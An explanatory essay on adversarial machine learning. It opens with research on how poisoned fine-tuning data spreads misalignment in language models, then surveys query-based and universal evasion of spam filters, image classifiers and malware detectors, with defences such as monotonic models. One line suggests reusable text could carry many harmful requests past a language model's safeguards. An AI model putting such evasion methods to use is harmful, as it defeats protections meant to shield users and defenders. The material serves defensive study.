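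To show convincingly that the effects of poisoning stay confined to the training subject, a study would need to test the model on questions both closely and distantly related to that subject, including some that share only its format or setting. It would need to score several behaviours separately and compare the poisoned model with both the original model and an otherwise identical one trained on good answers. Even then, the results would not cover contexts that nobody thought to test. A researcher who knows the training data can guess some likely contexts, such as code or fishing, but a defender who does not know the data are poisoned has no such clue.

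### Why the misbehaviour spreads

One explanation for the spread is that the model represents different kinds of questions similarly. If it represents questions about medicine and money in much the same way, training it to answer one kind badly will also affect its answers to the other. Another explanation is that the training data do not show where the behaviour should stop, because a dataset of only bad answers contains no examples of questions the model should answer well.

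Li and colleagues found strong evidence that representations matter. They took 822 real user questions that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully, and measured how close each one was to the training data in the original model's internal features. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Prediction is harder than this correlation suggests, because it was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, using the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest. Distance also did not predict which random tokens would make an answer worse.

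Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap more directly and found that when the model's features for a test question overlapped more with its features for the training questions, fine-tuning tended to change both in more similar directions. Overlap with random directions predicted almost nothing. A question's features before fine-tuning also explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned the answers were afterwards.

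They also looked for a narrow solution by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training. In a model trained on risky financial advice, no schedule made behaviour elsewhere much better without also making the model fit the advice less well. On the larger sets of test questions, the biggest improvement without a worse fit was between one and four points out of 100. They tested one model on one dataset and did not change the training examples.

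How far misalignment spreads depends on the data around the bad examples as well as on the model's representations. Mixing in 5% ordinary examples removed most of the misalignment on general questions, and so did giving users a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code. Format also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Across these and similar tests, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions.

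The data also affect which internal features underlie the misbehaviour. Li and colleagues found that bad medical and financial advice push a model in nearly the same "misalignment direction", but that bad medical advice and insecure code do not. Removing the direction found with insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. These results count against earlier work suggesting that different bad datasets share nearly the same direction, which a defender could remove to correct the misalignment from all of them.

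The two explanations are compatible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model cannot learn where to limit a behaviour unless its training examples are varied enough and lie far enough apart in its internal features. On this view, the data determine whether the model learns any boundary, and its representations influence where that boundary falls. In the fish recipe example, the data were consistent with misbehaving only when someone asked for a seafood recipe. The model did learn a boundary, since it answered ordinary questions normally, but it also misbehaved when the prompt involved a bored traveller on a fishing boat.

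An attacker who controls only data can therefore probably keep the damage out of most conversations, but he has less control over which related conversations it reaches. Whether more careful data would give him that control is an open question. One test would be to add harmless conversations about the sea to the fish recipes and see whether the misbehaviour was then limited to recipes or appeared in some other context that the added data didn't cover.

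## Evading a classifier one input at a time

An attacker who cannot touch the training data has to take the classifier as it is and look for inputs that it gets wrong. Suppose a spam filter misses 2% of the variants of a message, and each miss is independent of the others. A spammer who sends 100 variants gets at least one through with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If a filter misses 2% of variants, a spammer needs only 35 variants for an even chance of getting one through. Halving the miss rate to 1% still leaves him a 63% chance with 100 variants. The filter would have to miss no more than about one variant in a thousand to reduce that chance below 10%.

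A spammer who wants to disguise each of 100 different messages has a harder task. If he tries 100 variants of every message, he can expect about 87 messages to get through, but the chance that all of them do is less than one in a million. To have an even chance of getting them all through, he must be ready to try up to about 250 variants of each. He would send about 5,000 variants in total, because he can stop trying variants of a message once one succeeds.

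### Misses that come together, and limits on attempts

Near-copies of a message tend to succeed or fail together. If the filter classifies all 100 variants the same way, they amount to a single attempt, and the spammer has a 2% chance of getting a message through. If the variants fall into ten independent groups of ten, and the filter classifies all the messages within a group the same way, his chance is 18%.

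The 2% may also be an average over easy and hard messages. Suppose one sales pitch in ten has a weakness that lets each variant through with probability 20%, and the other nine never get through. The average miss rate is still 2%, but a spammer who sticks to one pitch has at most a 10% chance of getting a message through, however many variants he sends. Spreading the same 100 attempts evenly over ten pitches raises his chance to 61%, but an attacker who must deliver one particular message can't switch pitches.

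Allowing only ten attempts per account cuts a spammer's chance of success from 87% to 18% if misses are independent, but he can open more accounts. A risk of permanent exclusion is more effective. Suppose each blocked message carries a 5% chance that the service identifies the spammer and bans him permanently. Each attempt then has a 2% chance of succeeding and a 4.9% chance of getting him banned, so his chance of ever succeeding is 2/6.9, or 29%, however many times he tries.

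All these figures describe a spammer who picks his variants blindly. One who learns from each verdict can do better.

### The price of a particular message

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, modelled an attacker who submits inputs to a classifier and sees only whether it accepts them. Each submission is a query. He knows which features the classifier uses, and he starts with one message that it blocks and one that it accepts. He also has an ideal message x*, the one that would sell best, and every departure from it has a price:

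cost(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|,

where xᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is the price of changing it. Removing the product's name would cost a spammer more than removing most other words. He wants the cheapest message that the filter accepts, or one that costs at most k times as much. Lowd and Meek call a type of classifier learnable in this sense if the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting messages.

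The cost function represents how strongly the attacker prefers some messages to others. If every accepted message suited him equally well, he would need no queries, because he already has an accepted message. At the other extreme, Lowd and Meek describe a filter with n yes-or-no features that accepts only two of the 2ⁿ possible messages. The attacker knows one and wants the other. Each blocked message rules out only itself, so he can only guess, and with 100 features there are about 10³⁰ possibilities.

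Evading a filter takes more effort when the attacker has to deliver a particular message. Let m(x) be the least effort needed to disguise message x. An attacker who needs any one of his messages to get through can choose the one with the smallest m(x). An attacker with only one message to deliver needs m(x) for that message, and one who wants all his messages to get through needs the sum of m(x) over all of them.

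Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can efficiently find low-cost disguises against linear classifiers. When the features can take any numerical value, he can come as close as he likes to the minimum cost with polynomially many queries. The minimum-cost disguise changes only the feature with the most influence on the verdict per unit of cost. When the features are yes-or-no and every change has the same cost, he can find a disguise whose cost is at most twice the minimum. He doesn't need to understand the whole classifier to do this, since the result holds even though determining whether a given feature ever affects the verdict is NP-complete.

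Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 features. The simulated attacker could change only words from a list. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of filter and list. The table gives the median, with the highest value in brackets.

| Filter and word list | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 23,000 English words | 23 (723) | 261,000 (6.5 million) |
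| Naive Bayes, 1,000 common words | 34 (761) | 25,000 (656,000) |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 random words | 31 (759) | 23,000 (755,000) |
| Maximum entropy, 23,000 English words | 10 (49) | 119,000 (646,000) |
| Maximum entropy, 1,000 common words | 12 (72) | 10,000 (95,000) |
| Maximum entropy, 1,000 random words | 12 (64) | 9,000 (78,000) |

The figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes trials and 28% of maximum entropy trials in which the attacker never found a first word that affected the classifier's decision. In the remaining trials, the cost of the attacker's disguise was at most 1.5 times the minimum.

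The spread within each row shows how much an attacker gains by being free to choose which message to disguise. Against naive Bayes, the typical message needed a few dozen changes and the hardest more than 700, which would probably leave little of the advertisement. A mail service should notice somebody testing 261,000 messages to disguise one, but Lowd and Meek say that an attacker who knows the domain could manage with far fewer. They designed their method to be easy to analyse, not to save queries. The filters date from 2005 and stayed fixed during the tests. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns would still help him after the filter retrains.

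### When one region is convex

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended these results beyond linear classifiers to convex-inducing classifiers, whose accepted region or blocked region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball but not in a ring. Convex-inducing classifiers include linear classifiers and the intrusion detector that accepts everything inside a sphere.

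Let D be the number of features, and suppose the attacker will accept a cost up to 1 + ε times the minimum. Let L be the number of times he must halve his uncertainty about the minimum cost, on a logarithmic scale, to reach that precision. L is usually small. If he initially knows the minimum to within a factor of 1,000 and wants to come within 1% of it, L is 10.

| Convex region | Measure of cost | Queries needed |
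|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Sum of the changes | Of order L + D√L are enough |
| Accepted | Sum of the changes, or straight-line distance | Of order D⁵ are enough, ignoring logarithms |
| Blocked | Straight-line distance | At least α^((D−2)/2) in the worst case, where α = (1+ε)²/((1+ε)²−1) |

With D = 100 features and L = 10, the first row comes to fewer than 2,000 queries. No method could do much better, because any attacker needs at least D queries in the worst case. In the second row, D⁵ is polynomial, but at ten billion queries it is hardly practical. In the third, coming within 10% of the minimum takes more than 10³⁷ queries, and accepting twice the minimum still takes about 1.3 million.

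The first and third rows differ only in how the attacker measures cost. When cost is the sum of the changes, the messages at a given cost form a shape with 2D corners, each of which changes a single feature. If the filter blocks all the corners and its blocked region is convex, it must also block everything between them, so the attacker needs only 2D queries to learn that no message at or below that cost will get through. When cost is straight-line distance, the shape is a ball. A small region of accepted messages could touch it in any of exponentially many directions, and the attacker learns little about the others from a blocked message in one direction.

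Nelson and colleagues proved these bounds for an attacker who can submit any combination of feature values. A real spammer has to submit actual emails, and it is often hard to write one with a given set of feature values. He may also know only some of the features and get unreliable feedback. A message may contain something he cannot change, such as the link he wants people to click. He then has fewer changes to test, but he may have to alter the rest of the message more to evade the classifier, and there may be no change that works.

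### Why most inputs might lie near a mistake

Query bounds describe how many queries an attacker needs to find a small change that evades the classifier, but not how small that change will be. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that in some spaces almost every input lies close to one that the classifier gets wrong, no matter how the classifier works.

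The argument relies on a property called concentration of measure. In a concentrated space, any set that holds at least half of the inputs is within a short distance b of nearly all the others. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from such a set. Suppose a classifier errs on a share ε of inputs, and ε is larger than α(b).

More than half of all inputs lie within b of an error, because the errors make up more than α(b) of the inputs. If at least half of all inputs lay farther than b from every error, then by the definition all but a share α(b) of inputs would lie within b of that half. The errors exceed that share, so some of them would also lie within b of that half, which is a contradiction. Applying the definition again, to the majority that lies within b of an error, shows that nearly all inputs lie within a somewhat longer distance of an error.

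One such space consists of inputs with n independent features, where distance is the number of features that differ. There, all but a share

e^(−b²/n)/ε

of inputs lie within b changes of an error. If the classifier errs on 1% of inputs, 99% of inputs lie within about 3√n changes of a mistake. This is 31 changes for 100 features, which is a lot, but 304 for 10,000 features (3%) and 3,035 for a million (0.3%). The same mathematics makes learners without randomness easy to poison, because a training set of independently drawn examples is also a point in such a space, with each labelled example as one feature.

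The theorem guarantees that a nearby mistake exists, but not that an attacker can find it. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that an attacker can find one in polynomial time when the features are independent.

The theorem concerns the goal of finding a separate disguise for each message. It does not provide one change that works for every input, and each message may need its own, just as households that all live within a mile of a shop walk different directions and distances to reach one.

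A nearby mistake may also be useless to the attacker, because it could be a legitimate message that the filter blocks. The argument still works if we count only missed spam as errors, as long as missed spam is common enough among all messages. But even then, an attacker who wants to send a loan offer might find that the closest missed spam advertises pills.

### Whether real data behave this way

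Features of real inputs are rarely independent. An email that contains "invoice" is more likely to contain "payment", and neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) therefore developed a way to measure concentration from a sample of real data.

They looked for a region that holds at least a share ε of the images but has as few other images as possible within distance b. If such a region exists, a classifier could in principle make all its mistakes there and leave most images safe. They applied the method to standard image collections and compared the results with the best robustly trained models. In most settings, those models were far more vulnerable than concentration required, so concentration cannot be the only reason that small changes fool them.

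The method shows that a region with few neighbours exists, but a learning algorithm might never produce a classifier whose errors all fall inside it. The limit also applies only to classifiers that make mistakes, since a perfect classifier would have no errors for an input to be near. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) makes this condition explicit in its definition.

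Concentration seems even less important for spam filters. With 290,000 independent features and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives an upper bound of 1,635 changes, but Lowd and Meek's attacker typically needed between 10 and 34. Their filters were easy to evade because they gave a few words a lot of weight, not because of a property of the space of all emails.

### Choosing the classifier at random

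A defender can make the attacker's search less reliable by keeping several classifiers and choosing one at random for each input. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, asked when this is worth doing. They first showed that if a learning algorithm can efficiently produce a good filter from labelled mail, an attacker can use the same algorithm on the filter's decisions to copy it closely. The copy is accurate for ordinary mail but may be less accurate for heavily disguised messages.

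Suppose the defender has two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and he uses the first with probability p. A targeted attacker prepares one input that fools one of them. If the defender happens to use that classifier, the attack succeeds. If he uses the other, it succeeds with probability 1 − Δ. The success rate is therefore

1 − Δ + pΔ against the first classifier, and 1 − pΔ against the second.

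The attacker picks whichever option has the higher success rate, so the defender does best with p = 1/2, even if one classifier is much more accurate than the other. This lowers the attacker's success rate to 1 − Δ/2.

Randomising between classifiers may help very little. Two classifiers that each err on 2% of inputs can disagree on at most 4%, so the attack still succeeds at least 98% of the time. More accurate classifiers agree more often, so randomising between them gives less protection, although Vorobeychik and Li do not recommend using inaccurate ones. Randomising would help more if the classifiers disagreed more often on disguised inputs than on ordinary ones. But even if they always disagreed on disguised inputs, a spammer who could send his message five times would get it through with probability 97%. An attacker who found an input that fooled both classifiers would succeed every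 time.

The defender must also keep the random choice of classifier secret until the attacker has committed to a message, because an attacker who knew which classifier would judge the message would tailor it to that one. A learner that randomises against poisoning can keep its guarantee even when the attacker sees its choice.

Against indiscriminate attacks, Vorobeychik and Li found that the defender should typically use the more accurate classifier all the time. In their simplest model, the attack spoils a share s of all inputs, whichever classifier judges them. If the classifiers' ordinary error rates are ε₁ and ε₂, the defender's total error is

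s + (1 − s)(pε₁ + (1 − p)ε₂).

With s = 30% and error rates of 4% and 2%, the total is 31.4% if the defender always uses the better classifier and 32.1% if he picks one by tossing a coin. Randomising helps in this model only when the better classifier is sufficiently easier to attack, because randomising can then lead the attacker to target the other one.

Barreno and colleagues gave similar advice in 2006, but their reason was that an indiscriminate attacker could switch to another message. Vorobeychik and Li's attacker tampers with a broad class of inputs, and randomising between classifiers does not stop him because they assume that his tampering works equally well against either one. A spammer who put the same disguise on all his messages would fit neither description. If the disguise fooled only one of two classifiers, choosing between them by coin toss for each message would stop about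 half of his mail.

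## One change that hides a whole class of malicious inputs

A disguise that works on one message will work on nearly all of them if it lowers every message's score by the same amount. Linear classifiers make this possible. A linear spam filter multiplies each feature of a message by a weight, adds up the results,

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. If a spammer adds the same content v to every message, the new score is

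score(x + v) = score(x) + score(v).

The shift, score(v), does not depend on x. Suppose the scores of spam messages follow a bell curve with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. The filter then misses about one spam message in 700. Content that lowers every score by 4 moves the average to −1, and about 84% of the spam gets through. If it lowers them by 5, about 98% gets through.

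Disguising each message separately would reduce the average shift only from 4 to about 3, and the spammer would have to work out the right amount for every message.

In practice, the shift varies between messages. Many filters record only whether a word occurs, so adding a word that a message already contains changes nothing. But spam contains few of the words that best indicate legitimate mail, so the variation is usually small.

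### Good words

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many added words this takes. They used two linear filters trained on Hotmail messages, as in their study of disguises for single messages. They scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Any list of words whose weights sum to −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through. The table shows how long the list must be, with the number of test messages in brackets.

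| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| From public word counts, without testing the filter | 112 | 149 |
| Any helpful words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| The most helpful words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Against naive Bayes, about 62,000 queries produced a list of 29 words that could disguise half of all blocked spam. The simulated attacker typically needed about four times as many queries to disguise a single message. The two search methods had different aims, so the comparison is rough, but finding a shared disguise clearly did not take many more queries than finding one for a single message.

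Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier to fool for an attacker who could test messages against it. It gave some words very large weights. Its most legitimate-looking word supplied 63% of the shift that the median spam message needed to pass as legitimate, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

### When the score is not linear

In a nonlinear classifier, the same addition can affect two inputs differently. A filter might treat the word "invoice" as a good sign in a plain message and a bad sign in one with an attachment. For a small change v, the score moves by about

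∇f(x) · v,

where the gradient ∇f(x) shows how strongly the score responds to each feature at x. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere. In a nonlinear one the gradient varies, and a change that hides one message may expose another.

How much this hinders the attacker depends on how much the gradients have in common. Suppose he has 100 messages whose gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other. A change in the best single direction then lowers each score only a tenth as much as a change of the same size tailored to that message, so he needs a change ten times as large. But if half of each gradient's squared length lies in one shared direction, a change in that direction is 71% as effective as a tailored one and needs to be only 1.4 times as large.

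Image classifiers turned out to have such shared directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one faint pattern that would change a network's label for most photographs. They called a perturbation v universal if its size is at most ξ and

P[f(x + v) ≠ f(x)] ≥ 1 − δ,

where f(x) is the label and δ is the share of images on which the pattern may fail. No colour value changed by more than 10 on a scale of about 250, so people could hardly see the pattern. They computed it from 10,000 images and tested it on 50,000 others. The table shows how often it changed the label, both for the network it was made for and for five others.

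| Network used to make the pattern | Labels changed in that network | Labels changed in the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42–72% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 40–74% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 46–51% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39–46% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 56–73% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 54–74% |

Even a pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed GoogLeNet's label for more than 30% of new images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that different parts of a network's decision boundary are geometrically related. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), which describes the same idea, the directions perpendicular to the boundary at different points lie mostly in a space with far fewer dimensions than the images have.

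These rates count any change of label. With a thousand classes, an image can be mislabeled in 999 ways, whereas a malicious file must be labeled "benign" to evade detection. However, the patterns tended to push images towards a few dominant labels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect cover large regions of the space of images. If "benign" is such a label in a malware detector, one change could cause many kinds of malware to be labeled benign. Similarly, one reusable piece of text might get many different harmful requests past a language model's safeguards.

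### Universal evasion of malware detectors

Many malware detectors extract a list of features from a program, such as the permissions it requests, without running it. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) explains why adding harmless content helps malware evade these detectors even when they use neural networks. The first layer of such a network gives each feature a set of numbers and adds these up over all the features in the program. Negative contributions from harmless features can therefore cancel the evidence from malicious ones before it reaches the nonlinear part of the network. The added features can also strengthen the network's internal signs of a harmless program until they outweigh the remaining evidence of malware.

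They attacked Android detectors by adding up to 100 pieces of code from legitimate apps to each malicious app, stopping when the detector accepted it. An attacker who knew the model and chose the best piece at each step got 96% of the detected malware through, averaged over all the detectors except those in which added features can never lower the score. An attacker who knew nothing about the detector and picked pieces at random still got 62% through. Neither attack is universal, since each app received its own additions. But the random attacker did not tailor his choices to the app, so his success suggests that ordinary harmless code makes many kinds of malware look more benign to detectors. An attacker with one fixed set of additions might do worse, because he could not stop as soon as the detector accepted the app.

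Truly universal attacks on Windows malware detectors also exist. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) describes one by Labaca-Castro and colleagues, who found a single short sequence of changes to apply to every file. These changes evaded the target detector with high probability and left the malware working.

CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network, had this weakness. In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber announced a "universal bypass" for it. By their account in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the same kind of harmless addition hid all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a success rate of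 about 85% and reports that Cylance's own tests found 50%.

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied that this was "not a universal bypass as reported" but a way around one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. Both sides may have been right. Under the definition used for images, a change is universal if it works on a large enough share of inputs, and even 50% is a large share. The company argued that the product had other layers of protection, and the published success rates don't measure how often the disguised malware would also have got past those.

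BlackBerry Cylance removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight. The company's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that a testing organisation, SE Labs, then tried the original technique and others at the company's request, and the updated product caught every variation. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published attack but thought the remaining features would almost certainly still allow similar ones. The test does not contradict this, since it covered only the techniques that SE Labs tried.

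Studies disagree on how well a disguise made for one malware detector works against others. *MAB-Malware* (2020) found that files disguised for one learned detector often evaded another, even though one was a set of decision trees using extracted features and the other was a neural network reading raw bytes. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that disguises made for one detector were generally less effective against others. In both studies each file had its own disguise, so neither shows how well a single disguise shared by many files would work against other detectors.

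*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) comes closer to testing this. Against most of the defences it tested, sets of changes reused exactly on several files evaded detection much less often than other attacks did. However, these sets were created to disguise individual files and happened to recur. An attacker who searched for one set that worked on as many files as possible would probably do better.

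Disguising each malicious input separately can also still defeat current commercial systems. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how researchers worked with Gmail staff to build malware samples that evaded Gmail's entire detection pipeline. They started by attacking Magika, a neural network in the pipeline that its developers had not designed to resist such attacks.

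### Looking normal

An anomaly detector learns what common, harmless inputs look like and flags anything that differs too much from them. In a mimicry attack, the attacker makes malicious inputs resemble those common ones.

Adding the same content to every malicious input works less well against the intrusion detector than against a linear filter. The detector accepts every event inside a sphere of radius R around the average, c. If an attacker shifts all his events by v, an event x gets through only if x + v lies within R of c, which means that x lies within R of c − v. One shift can therefore hide only malicious events that already fit inside a single sphere of radius R. If his events are more spread out than normal ones, he needs several shifts, or a rule that changes each event by a different amount.

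Such a rule can be simple but may restrict the attacker a lot. Suppose a mail service flags accounts that send unusually many messages, and almost all honest accounts send fewer than 50 a day. A spammer can avoid being flagged by staying below 50, whatever he is advertising. At 40 messages a day, though, he would need 25,000 account-days to send a million messages. The detector limits how much he can send, even though it identifies none of his mail as spam.

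Defenders sometimes combine an ordinary classifier with a drift detector, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. A universal perturbation must then make malware look harmless to the classifier without making it look unusual to the drift detector. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) tested universal perturbations against such combinations. Larger perturbations generally fooled the classifier more often. Perturbations made with a substitute classifier worked better against Transcendent, a drift detector that takes the classifier's boundary into account, than against another detector, CADE. They moved the malware deep into the benign region, far from the boundary where Transcendent would flag it.

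Rare kinds of malware may get through without any disguise, because a classifier trained on common malware has never learned to recognise them. In the Android data used by Herzog and colleagues, 85% of the distinct features in the test period had not occurred in the training year. Most of the detectors they tested use a fixed list of 10,000 features and ignore everything else. During the test period, the list covered only 27% of the median app's features. A malicious program whose telltale features are not on the list looks harmless to such a detector.

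An anomaly detector might flag this program because it is unfamiliar, but it would also flag unfamiliar legitimate programs. Catching missed malware of this kind requires new training examples or a wider choice of features, while catching mimicry requires features that the attacker cannot easily imitate. A study of evasion should therefore leave out malware that the detector missed from the start, as Herzog and colleagues did when they calculated their success rates.

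### Reuse makes a disguise easier to find

A disguised attack must also still work. This limits how much spam and images can change, because a person will look at them. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out that victims do not inspect the contents of program files, so malware can change a great deal as long as it still runs. But an attacker without the source code may be unable to remove anything without breaking the program, so many attacks only add content.

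A disguise that must work for a whole class of files is more constrained than one made for a single file. It can use only changes that every file in the class permits, and it has to be strong enough for the files that are hardest to hide. It is therefore larger than most of the files need, and Salman and colleagues found that substantial changes to a program can reveal the technique used to disguise it.

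Reusing a disguise gives the defender more examples to learn from. Suppose each delivered message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading the mail service to block its disguise from then on. A disguise will then last for about 1,000 messages on average, however many different advertisements it could have hidden. To deliver ten million messages, a spammer would need about 10,000 disguises. At 62,000 test messages per disguise, he would send 62 test messages for every message delivered. If the chance were one in a million, he would need only about ten disguises, and searching for them would add little to the number of messages he sends.

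By the time of the good-word experiments, so many spammers had padded their messages with random dictionary words that adding such words made a message look more like spam. Lowd and Meek also tested whether retraining would make better word lists ineffective. They added up to 100 words from a list of 1,000 to each spam message until it got through, which reduced blocked spam by 63% to 99.9%, depending on the filter and the list. After retraining on 5,000 messages that included the disguised spam, both filters blocked at least 99.8% as much spam as before the attack.

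That result covers attacks the filter had learned from. Lowd and Meek assumed, and hoped, that defenders could retrain faster than spammers could find new words. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker on an image classifier searches again after retraining. They continued training VGG-F on images, half of them with universal patterns added, then computed a new pattern for the retrained network. The new pattern changed the label of 76% of images, down from 94% before retraining, and the network's error on unaltered images rose slightly. In their poster on the same work, two further rounds of retraining and attack gave 80% and 79%.

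Training against universal changes has worked better for malware, where the attacker has fewer changes to choose from. In Android experiments, it limited an attacker who knew the model to a success rate of about 20%, but it also lowered malware detection by about three percentage points at a false positive rate of 1%. The attacker then has to find another change that works on everything.

The defender can also look for changes in the traffic as a whole, since thousands of files with the same additions alter the distribution of features. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) studies attackers who limit their changes to keep such signals small, and must therefore balance evading the classifier against staying unnoticed.

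### Detectors that added content cannot fool

A defender can rule out this whole family of disguises by making the detector monotonic, which means that adding features to an input never lowers its score:

f(S ∪ A) ≥ f(S)

for any set of features S and any additions A. If the detector flags a malicious program, it will flag every version of that program with added content. This protects against separate disguises as well as shared ones, and the defender doesn't need to know what the attacker will add.

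A linear filter with no negative weights is monotonic and has no good words. As *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) explains, such a model can recognise only features of the malicious class. It loses accuracy because harmless features can no longer offset a few suspicious words in a legitimate message. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) started with a network that could not be fooled by adding features, then loosened the restriction to regain accuracy.

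The table shows Herzog and colleagues' results for four kinds of Android detector. F1 is a score out of 100 that is high only if the detector finds most of the malware and raises few false alarms. The evasion column gives the success rate of the attacker who knew the model. This attacker never succeeded against a monotonic version.

| Detector | F1, ordinary version | Evasion, ordinary version | F1, monotonic version |
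|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 100% | 23.6 |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 100% | 23.9 |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 100% | 13.1 |
| Herzog and colleagues' design | 48.1 | 96.5% | 38.4 |

MalSets turns each feature into a list of 200 numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position. Added features can raise these maximums but cannot lower them, and the final step gives them all non-negative weights. Only that last step has to be restricted, so the network can still learn how to represent each feature without constraints. MalSets can also use features that did not occur in training, which raised its F1 by 3.4 points.

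Some of the lost accuracy is unavoidable. If a legitimate app has every feature that the detector can read in a malicious app, a monotonic detector must give the legitimate app at least as high a score. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affected 32% of the malware when the detector used 10,000 features, and 3% when it used all of them.

The guarantee also depends on the features. Gimenez and colleagues proved that a monotonic model resists an attacker if no change the attacker can make lowers any feature. They hand-picked 40 features of Windows programs that meet this condition, and measured accuracy as the chance that a malicious program scores higher than a harmless one (guessing gives 50%). Making a neural network monotonic lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 69.0%. Eight kinds of attack, tried on 200 malware samples, all failed against both versions, so the monotonic version was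 not measurably harder to evade in this test, despite its proof.

On EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, the monotonic network resisted attacks on 71.5% of the samples, compared with 82.0% for the ordinary network. Some EMBER features measure the proportion of a file made up of a certain byte, which an attacker can lower by adding other bytes. Monotonic detectors are also vulnerable to attackers who can remove or replace malicious features without breaking the program.

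Whether a monotonic detector is worth using depends on how many attackers disguise malicious apps by adding content. Herzog and colleagues simulated three years in which the attacker disguised every malicious app and the detectors retrained each month on 400 newly labelled apps, which could include disguised ones. Retraining cut the evasion rate against MalSets's ordinary counterpart from 96.5% to 24.5%, though the linear model was still evaded every time. MalSets kept an F1 of 38.4 with or without attacks. Its ordinary counterpart's F1 was almost ten points higher without attacks, at 48.1, but fell to 36.7 when every malicious app was disguised.
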